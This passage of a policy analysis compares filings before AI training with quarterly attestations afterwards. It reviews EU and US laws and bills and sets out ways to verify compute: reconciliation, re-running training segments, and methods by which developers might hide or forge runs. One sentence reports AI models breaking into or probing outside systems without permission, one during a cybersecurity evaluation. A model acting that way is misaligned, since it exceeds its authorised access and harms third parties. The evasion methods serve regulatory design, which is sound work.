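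The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system for two years. These plants had auditors assigned to them at random instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for real measurements. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

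Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a type of air pollution, they reported 93 percent of plants as compliant, but when engineers repeated the measurements, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19 percent. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Honest measurements would have cost more at most plants, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

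The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better firms.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid the auditor, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They also doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if they were paid centrally. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, although the researchers hadn't randomised the timing.

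An AI authority could copy this whole arrangement. Developers would pay into a common fund, the authority would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the audits. If five to ten companies attested every quarter and auditors checked every attestation, the second team would repeat only four to eight audits a year. The authority should also check the logs of runs that companies report just below the threshold. Such reports wouldn't prove that a company lied, since an honest company might choose that size to avoid paperwork.

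However, the engineers in Gujarat could take their own samples of the air and water. An auditor who re-checks a finished training run has to work from records, so a second auditor who reads the same falsified log will make the same mistake as the first. Repeated audits would probably be less effective for AI unless the auditors also had evidence from outside the company, such as electricity bills.

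In each year of the experiment, between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group filed no audit report, although the state could close a plant for this. Some had shut down or argued that the rule didn't apply to them, while others took the risk. The reform made no significant difference to the number of reports filed. So better auditing can make the reports more truthful, but the authority still has to pursue companies that don't file.

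### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation clinics, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. In 2005, a jury acquitted him of all 36 charges, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported, although 15 former executives had pleaded guilty.

Scrushy's lawyers agreed that there had been a fraud. They argued that the accounting staff had hidden it from him, according to PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Five former chief financial officers testified against him, but the defence said they were lying for selfish reasons. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* called the verdict a crushing defeat for the effort to bring a false-certification case.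 The verdict shows how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew, though one jury's decision in the defendant's home town doesn't show that such charges generally fail.

The person who went to prison for falsely certifying a financial report was Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's chief financial officers, one level below the chief executive. He pleaded guilty to that and other crimes and received 27 months, according to *Former HealthSouth CFO Gets 27 Months*. Smith was also the main whistle-blower, and Associated Press' *HealthSouth whistle-blower gets jail and $1.5 million fine* (2005) described his sentence as the longest in the case so far. If officers expect the harshest punishment for coming forward, they have little reason to do so. An AI law could offer leniency to an officer who reports a false attestation before investigators find it.

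The new certification duty, which took effect on 30 July 2002, seems to have led some people inside the company to resist, but it didn't stop a false filing. According to the Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, some accounting staff refused to make any more false entries that August, and a senior officer balked at signing the quarterly report. In a separate case against another executive, William Owens, the Department alleged that Owens met Smith to persuade him to sign. The report was filed with a false certification on about 14 August.

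The indictment also alleges that the conspirators made few false entries for clinics in states that required separate audits of certain facilities. If so, the audits deterred false entries at those clinics, but the fraud continued at others. An AI developer might likewise move a covert run to a site that the auditors don't visit, so the auditors need a complete list of the developer's sites, including rented ones.

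An executive could less plausibly claim ignorance of a very large training run than of accounting entries. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 10,000 H100s for a month at 40 percent utilisation, and an executive who controls the company's chips would probably notice their absence. At MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, 16 chips could do the work in 18 days. A chief executive could easily not know about such a run, so the internal sign-offs and the duty to inquire matter more at low thresholds.

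### After the model exists

The main objection to periodic attestation is that it comes too late. Even in the quarterly example, the officer signs a month after a covert run has ended, and by then the company could have used the model or sent copies of its parameters abroad. An authority that finds out about the run can punish the company but may not be able to recover every copy. Attestation alone can't prevent certain models from ever existing, which is what MIRI intends a treaty to do.

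One argument for attestation is that it rests on records, which an authority can check, while a certificate issued before launch rests on plans. The prospect of a later report can also change what people do beforehand. In Gujarat, audits described plants' past emissions, but the plants knew that more audits would follow. Those with more truthful auditors reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

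This deterrent may be weaker for AI. A polluting plant gains a little each day it breaks the rules and expects another audit next year, whereas a developer might gain most of what it wants from a single covert run. An officer who knows in January that an attestation is due in April may still refuse to approve the run, but only if the officer hears about the run in time and thinks a lie would probably be discovered.

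## Which laws and bills ask for filings before training, and which for reports afterwards?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a company to get permission before it trains a large AI model. EU law requires a company to give notice once it knows a model will pass a compute threshold, which can be before training starts. American state laws require reports when a company releases a model, at regular intervals, or after a serious incident. Several bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further, but most would regulate the release of models rather than their training.

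### Laws that governments have already passed

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closest in current law to requiring a filing before training. The hypothetical developer knew on 15 January that its model would pass 10^25 FLOP, so if it planned to offer the model in Europe, it would have had to notify the Commission by 29 January. That is a month before the run's launch and three days before the developer filed its certificate under the imagined treaty. The notification doesn't allow the Commission to stop the run. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Otherwise it takes on further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

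Recital 112 of the Act gives the reasons for requiring notice so early. Companies plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Early notice also gives the Commission time to prepare before the model reaches the market. The recital describes this as especially important for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because the rules are harder to enforce after release.

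However, the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market. It would probably not cover a model that its developer trained abroad and used only for internal research, and a covert run might well produce such a model.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hypothetical model finished at 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would fall outside the law at first. Another month of post-training on the same 20,000 chips would bring it over the threshold.

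SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these larger developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

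This summary resembles a periodic attestation only in its timing. It describes risks, not compute, and the developer doesn't have to declare that it did no other large runs. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that left a covert run out of its summary might break the law. But the state would have to show that the omission was misleading, which is harder than proving that a direct denial was false. The law also doesn't specify which executive must sign the summary.

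Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its rules are similar, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois approved its own law, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Illinois requires outside evaluations, which legislators in California and New York considered requiring but removed from their bills. CSIS lists four measures shared by all the American and international frameworks it studied, and notice of a planned training run isn't one of them. The four are a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks.

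### Earlier attempts to reach the start of training

The United States briefly required companies to report planned training. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing large models or intended to. The initial threshold for most models was 10^26 FLOP. The reports had to cover ongoing and planned training, the protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to demand information from industry.

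In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the department each quarter of any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once would also have had to confirm in later quarters that it had nothing further to report.

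One filing would therefore have contained both a record and a forecast. This design is efficient, because officials could have compared each quarter's activity with the plans in the previous filing, and companies would have needed only one procedure. Its weakness is that filings were due on fixed quarterly dates, whenever a run launched. If the hypothetical run had been large enough to count, managers could easily have left it out of the filing due on 15 January, the day they approved it. It would then have first appeared in the 15 April filing, 45 days after training began. The six-month forecast would have given reliable notice only of runs planned well in advance. An extra filing for runs planned between the quarterly dates would have solved the problem.

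The department never adopted the rule. The proposal was based on an instruction in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

California came close to enacting a stricter law, SB 1047, which the legislature approved in August 2024. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely, but no authority would have had to approve the run. Afterwards, the chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have signed a statement of compliance every year.

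Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. These objections to regulating models by size are a particular problem for rules that apply before training, when a regulator knows how large a planned model is but little about how people will use it. CSIS counts the shutdown requirement among the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes it.

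The US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill by a group of senators that lapsed without a vote, would have required developers to evaluate a model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before releasing it and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then have started a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the release. It would have had to give the developer an explanation, and the developer could have asked for a second review or appealed.

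The bill would have affected training in two ways, by requiring developers to follow federal red-teaming standards during development and by requiring owners of very large data centres to report their location. The reporting threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents. The hypothetical developer's 30,000 chips could have trained a model past the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 98 days without the data centre's owner having to report it. The developer could also have used this model internally without a review, because the review applied only to models that a developer wanted to provide to others.

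| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Who files or signs | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model passes the threshold, or the company knows it will | 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks | The company | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53, risk summaries | Calendar | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets | The company | $1 million per violation | In force |
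| California SB 53, model reports | Release | 10^26 FLOP | By the day of release | The company | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, incident reports | A safety incident | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | The company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Calendar, including runs planned within six months | 10^26 FLOP | Quarterly | The company | One year in prison and $10,000 | Never adopted |
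| California SB 1047 | Start of training, then calendar | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Before training, then yearly | Chief technology officer or above, for the yearly statement | For violations that cause harm, 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI bill | Release | 10^26 FLOP | Before release, with a review of up to 90 days | The company | Ten years in prison for releasing a prohibited model; $1 million a day for other violations | Lapsed |

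### What Congress is considering

The current federal government also focuses on release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began considering a review of such models. In June it issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme and doesn't require a filing before training. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, advises them to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a release.

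Outsiders can't tell exactly which models the scheme covers. Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the administration has decided not to publish the framework or its thresholds. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a process that may be classified. The scheme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. According to CSIS, the government used export controls on 12 June to block non-citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

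Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn this practice into law. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them, and independent organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should require every AI company to accept independent monitors. Such monitors might learn of a training run early, but approval would come after training.

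The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first in July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards.

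The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets most of its deadlines by the calendar. Large developers would publish a safety framework, then review it each year and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it has at least 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer to publish its framework. A newcomer could therefore be three months into its first large run before it has to publish anything.

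The definition of a large developer leaves another gap. A company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that sells nothing could therefore spend $5 billion and still not be required to have a framework or an audit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft on which the bill is based applied a revenue test to every frontier developer, whereas the state laws apply one only to large developers.

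The July text also lets regulators raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Every two years, they must consider whether to raise it, taking into account improvements in algorithms. Those improvements would be a reason to lower it, since they let models below the threshold, which the bill wouldn't cover, catch up with today's models above it.

Developers would choose and pay their annual auditors, although neither could have a financial interest in the other. A similar arrangement produced the many false reports in Gujarat. Under the bill, the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment from a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would have a reason not to be lenient, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it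 had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would intervene earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the center could probably limit the size of training runs without approving each one. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous activity almost immediately.

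Only the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would clearly require permission to train. Its main backers are Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system run by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies working on "advanced" AI would have to give its secretary full access to their data centres and computer systems. The secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could change the threshold as the technology improved. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten.

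| Bill | Start of training or release? | Who tests or decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release: the government could block a dangerous model | Independent organisations test; the Commerce Department oversees | Revised from the July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Release: approval required | Independent organisations test; the Commerce Department oversees | Introduced on 3 December |
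| SAFE AI Act | Internal use and release, with possible limits on training inputs | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Training: permit required for "advanced" AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | House bill |

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Some AI executives now want the government to have power over training. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and OpenAI later paused the training of its most capable models. Four subscribers to AI services responded with a proposed class action, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Companies would be much less exposed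 to this charge if a law required them to slow down.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what such a law might contain. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

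The waiting period would start after one model was trained and before it contributed to another's training. Evaluators could test a finished model instead of only reviewing a plan, and could still act before the next run benefited from it. To block a run, though, the government would have to know about it beforehand. It could learn of the run from a pre-run certificate or from evaluators inside the company, but evaluators can report only what they see.

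David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable for any system that requires official consent, since officials can delay a newcomer and large companies can more easily withstand a delay. It is weaker against notification, which wouldn't delay anyone's run. A high threshold also limits the burden on small companies, though not on a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

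### Why most rules wait for release

The laws passed so far apply when a model passes a threshold or reaches the public, after an incident, or on a regular schedule. None requires a filing before training can start. Among the proposals, SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training, the Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit, and the SAFE AI Act could limit training inputs. SB 1047 was vetoed, and the other two have not yet passed.

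Supporters of lighter rules often argue that governments know too little to decide in advance. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 reflects the concern that acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. California therefore asks companies to manage the risks, disclose their evidence and allow the state to check it. The disclosures should then help legislators write better rules. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws to support this checking, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

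Legislators also worry about competition. The 2024 bill declared that the United States should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries and that new requirements shouldn't shut out newcomers. CSIS adds a political explanation, which is that the most demanding state bills failed while those that resembled what companies already did became law. Companies prefer rules that leave decisions to them, and a rule about when they may start training gives them less freedom than a requirement to publish a framework.

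There is also a practical reason, since both the 2024 bill and the MONITOR Act depend on tests of a finished model, which nobody can run before training.

These are mostly reasons not to require consent. They are weak objections to requiring notification, which would give the government some of the evidence that California says it needs. The EU already requires notification, and the Commerce Department's proposal would have required it in the United States.

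Events in 2026 have also weakened the case for waiting until release to review models. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. In one case, a Claude model reached real third-party systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. A review that begins when a company wants to sell its model can't prevent harm during the company's own testing. The SAFE AI Act would address part of this problem by requiring tests before internal use. Florida has instead asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models unless it has independent safety guardrails.

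## Can the certified compute figures be checked?

A filing helps an authority only if someone can test its figures. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier must check declared work, confirm that it followed the rules, look for undeclared work on known clusters and search for hidden clusters. A cheat can exploit any weak check, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest one.

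Finding hidden clusters takes chip tracking, satellites and intelligence work. For known clusters, an authority can work with plans, measurements and records.

### Before the run

The easiest test is whether the numbers in the plan are consistent with each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests comparing the compute estimated from chips and training time with the compute estimated from the model's size and data.

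Suppose the hypothetical developer wanted to stay below the 10^25 threshold and certified 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its 20,000 chips over 90 days. At full speed, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. A reviewer could use simple arithmetic to see that the certified figure implies a utilisation of 6 percent, far below the usual range.

Smaller lies are harder to spot. Erben and colleagues would treat two estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and they note that even careful estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer planning a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report half that figure, which would be below the threshold but still within a factor of two of the truth. But the factor of two comes from cases where outsiders had to guess some inputs. A company knows its own inputs, so an authority could reasonably demand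 much closer agreement, perhaps the 30 percent the Commission already expects.

The reviewer also has to know whether the model is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count in the formula. If a model has 500 billion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it takes about a tenth of the compute of an ordinary model of the same size. A certificate that gives only the total parameter count is therefore nearly useless for this test.

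The timing of the filing also involves a trade-off. Erben and colleagues would have companies file when they commit their chips, usually between a few days and two weeks before training. By then, a company has finished its test runs and has a good idea of the utilisation it will achieve. The hypothetical company files four weeks ahead, when it may still be running those tests. The authority could accept a range at that stage and ask for a corrected figure at launch.

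A developer can pass all these checks by lying consistently, because both estimates come from it. Cloud companies could supply independent figures for rented chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's total FLOP to the American export-control authorities or accredited auditors twice a year, supported by billing and utilisation records. But a bill gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and it isn't independent evidence if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Europe also faces a legal obstacle, according to Erben and colleagues, because about 75 percent of data centres are outside it.

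### During the run

Once training starts, an authority can compare activity at the site with the certificate. If the hypothetical developer has certified 20,000 chips from 1 March, the power draw should rise at about that date and stay high until training ends. A rise in early February would suggest the developer had started before its certified date.

Power readings can't identify the job, though, because climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Software that classifies jobs from usage data can do well when the operator cooperates, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suspect that a developer could make training look like ordinary use of a model just by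 running it 20 percent slower.

They suggest two ways to make disguise harder. An inspector could read the code of an approved job while recording its power draw, then compare later readings with that baseline without seeing the code again. The second method relies on chips needing to exchange much more data when they train a model together than when they answer text queries. A company could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors and cameras could check the cabling without anyone needing access to the code.

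This would suit the hypothetical developer's other 10,000 chips, if they really do serve customers. A group of 128 H100s running all quarter at 40 percent utilisation performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the 10^25 threshold. However, slow connections could prevent the company from offering images or video. Every group could also still easily reach MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

Authorities could also preserve evidence for later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. Devices inside the cluster would have access to more data, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues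 calculate that each could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so they could store only samples.

### After the run

Much of the later work builds on a scheme proposed in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In it, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and commits to the settings and data at the start. Inspectors collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, then re-run parts of the transcript on a computer cluster that both sides trust to check that the declared training produces those weights. A snapshot that fits no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. The scheme also requires governments to track chips from the factory, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

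The monitoring hardware for the full scheme doesn't exist yet, but researchers have developed the re-running part further. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides a run into short segments. For each one, it saves the model's state at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end. It publishes a hash covering a batch of segments, so it can't alter any of them afterwards. The verifier then picks a few at random and repeats them. If the trainer was honest, the repeated segments reproduce the recorded weights, apart from small rounding differences. The trainer can delete the segments the verifier didn't pick, which saves a lot of storage.

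Suppose the hypothetical developer divides its run of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 segments and an inspector repeats 30 of them. This takes 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a week on 1,000 H100s. If the developer invented a tenth of the segments, the chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9^30, about 4 percent. If it invented only one in a hundred, the chance is 74 percent, so a small sample can reliably catch only large fabrications.

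A developer might also forge a training record that passes re-running, and Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The developer could join pieces of different runs and present them as one. Only the few joins would be false, so a random sample would probably miss them. The developer could also write training code that copies in weights calculated earlier. Forgery becomes much harder if the starting weights and the order of the data are random, and if every segment gets a quick test, such as checking whether the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. But these defences have had limited experimental testing. Reinforcement learning is harder to protect because the model generates data as it trains, so nobody can fix the order in advance.

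*OVIG* (2026) explains that repeating even an honest run on a large training system rarely gives results identical to the last bit, so a verifier must allow some difference, and a forger can try to stay within it. A cryptographic proof could show, without a repeat run, that the computation took place, but such proofs still require too much computation for routine use in training large models.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that proposals don't always combine advance approval with checks on the finished run. Of the four proposals that require approval before training, only the 2025 MIRI draft includes re-running. The proposals by Aguirre and by Harack and colleagues include cryptographic proofs of training, while ControlAI's includes neither and relies on inspectors at the site.

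Erben and colleagues mention that a regulator could estimate a model's compute from its test scores, without access to the developer's records. The estimate might help the regulator choose which companies to inspect, but it's too imprecise to prove anything, since better data or algorithms can produce the same scores with less compute.

### Was there any other large run?

An authority can't detect a different run on other chips by repeating parts of the declared run. To do that, it needs reconciliation, which the technical literature calls compute accounting. According to Scher and Thiergart, the aim is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation.

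Take a company with a cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents. Over a quarter of 91 days, at 40 percent utilisation, its accounts might look like this:

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Work the chips could have done | 1.555 × 10^26 |
| Certified training runs | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Other work in the company's logs | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The unexplained amount is just enough for a run above the EU's threshold. It also equals the output of about 3,400 chips over the quarter, less than 7 percent of the cluster, and there are innocent explanations, since chips fail, wait for repairs or stand idle between jobs. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every half hour, although they put the effect of failures on utilisation in one large run at only about 1 percent. The authority should ask the company to explain the gap before accusing anyone.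 Power readings would help, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

The certificates make this calculation more informative. Without them, the company could account for the gap by claiming that its official run had been 10 percent larger. But if a certificate filed before the launch gave a budget of 1.0 × 10^26, the company would have to explain why the run grew and why it never amended the certificate.

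The other logged work deserves as much attention as the gap, because it is more than four times as large and the company wrote the logs. If a quarter of the work recorded as answering customers' queries was really training, that would be another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the queries to check whether the model gives the recorded answers. Slow connections between groups of chips could also rule out large-scale training on that part of the cluster.

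### How small a run could go unnoticed?

The accounts above depend heavily on the assumed utilisation of 40 percent. Each percentage point corresponds to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 37.3 percent, the gap disappears, and at 44 percent it grows to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues warn that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job and the hardware, and that there is no simple way to measure it from outside the chip.

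A developer could exploit this by understating how efficient it is. At 40 percent utilisation, the certified runs take 2.93 million chip-days. If the company actually reaches 50 percent, the same runs take 2.34 million, and the remaining 585,000 chip-days are enough for a covert run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company's declared compute totals would all be correct, and it would be lying only about how long the work took.

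Baker and colleagues would deal with this by assuming that every declared job ran about as efficiently as such jobs can. The company would then have to account for the 585,000 chip-days. But an honest company with badly tuned software would fail the test. The verifier could help such a company improve its software, or could check whether the power draw over time matches the declared job.

The authority can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips consume. But the energy needed per operation varies with the number format, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Developers also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the formula based on parameters and tokens gives. If the authority compares these two totals, they will differ even when the developer has reported honestly.

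Even if engineers solved these problems and reduced the total error to 1 percent, the error for this company would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a quarter, more than the 10^24 at which MIRI's draft would ban a run. With an error of 10 percent, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even a run above the EU's threshold could go unnoticed. A hidden run of 5 × 10^25, a third of the cluster's capacity, would still be noticeable. So reconciliation can rule out very large hidden runs at a company of this size, but it can't enforce a limit like MIRI's by itself.

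The margin is smaller at smaller sites. At a site with 3,200 chips, a 10 percent error is about 10^24 FLOP a quarter. The authority could reconcile each site's figures separately, but a developer with 15 such sites might do a little covert training at each. Baker and colleagues see a similar problem with small violations that add up across hidden and declared clusters, and suggest a lower threshold for each check, such as half the overall limit.

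Reconciling every quarter also helps, because a given percentage of a year's capacity is four times as much compute as the same percentage of a quarter's. A developer could still use part of the margin each quarter, so the authority should keep a running total. This makes steady covert use of chips easier to detect, because random errors tend to cancel out over several quarters. A company whose accounts always fall short deserves a closer look, even if no single gap is alarming.

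### Using the two documents together

A certificate doesn't cover the company's other work, while an attestation does. But the company writes the attestation when it already knows what it needs to hide, and it can adjust the reported size, length and efficiency of its official runs until the totals add up. When both documents exist, the attestation has to match the plan the company filed before training, and the authority can check it against the chips' total capacity.

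*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a technical version of this. The developer declares a hash of its training algorithm in advance. Afterwards, a verifier checks that the record of the run contains the same hash and that the final model matches that record. A treaty could use this approach to protect trade secrets. The company would file its compute budget openly but only a hash of its code and data list, and inspectors would see the originals only if they later audited the run. This wouldn't work under MIRI's draft, because reviewers have to read the code before they approve it.

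A company that plans a covert run from the beginning can still put false figures on its certificate, for instance by certifying 40 percent utilisation when it expects 50. To check the figure, the authority would have to compare it with what other companies achieve on similar chips, or re-run part of the training and time it.

These checks require much more access than a signed form does. For reconciliation, the authority needs a complete list of the company's chips, logs of all their work and meters that the company can't tamper with. Precise measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which Baker and colleagues expect would mean millions of devices worldwide. Fewer sensors would cost less but increase the error. For re-running, the authority needs the code, the training data and saved copies of the model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The re-runs would need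 a cluster acceptable to both sides, where the developer controls what information leaves, perhaps only a pass or a fail, and the verifier controls the machines.

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they examined need years of further research. They also argue that access can replace technology, since an inspector who may read all the code on a cluster doesn't need another way to infer what the cluster is doing. Rival states would find such access hard to accept. A national authority supervising its own companies has an easier task. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper notes that domestic companies tend to be less willing than hostile states to break the law, and that some of the tools would be excessive for them. The authority could start with plausibility checks, cloud bills and job logs.

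It could also start interviewing employees, which needs no new technology. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of a company's declarations that concern their work and asking whether those parts are correct. An engineer who spent March on a large run would notice if the company's attestation for that quarter left out that run. The method fails if the company restricts a covert run to a few loyal people, which may become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

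## Which timing gives the better chance of catching a covert run?

Nobody files a certificate for a covert run, so a duty to file before training can't reveal one by itself. The authority has to learn of the run some other way, perhaps from an employee, a cloud bill, a power meter or a foreign intelligence service. The filing duty helps once that evidence arrives, because evidence that an unfiled run is under way is then also evidence of a violation.

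Suppose an engineer tells the authority on 1 April that a company has been training a large model at a certain site since the beginning of March. If the law requires a certificate before launch, an official can check the run register, and if the run isn't listed, the company has already broken the law. If the law requires only a quarterly attestation, the tip doesn't yet establish a violation, because the company's report for January to March isn't due until 30 April and could still list the run.

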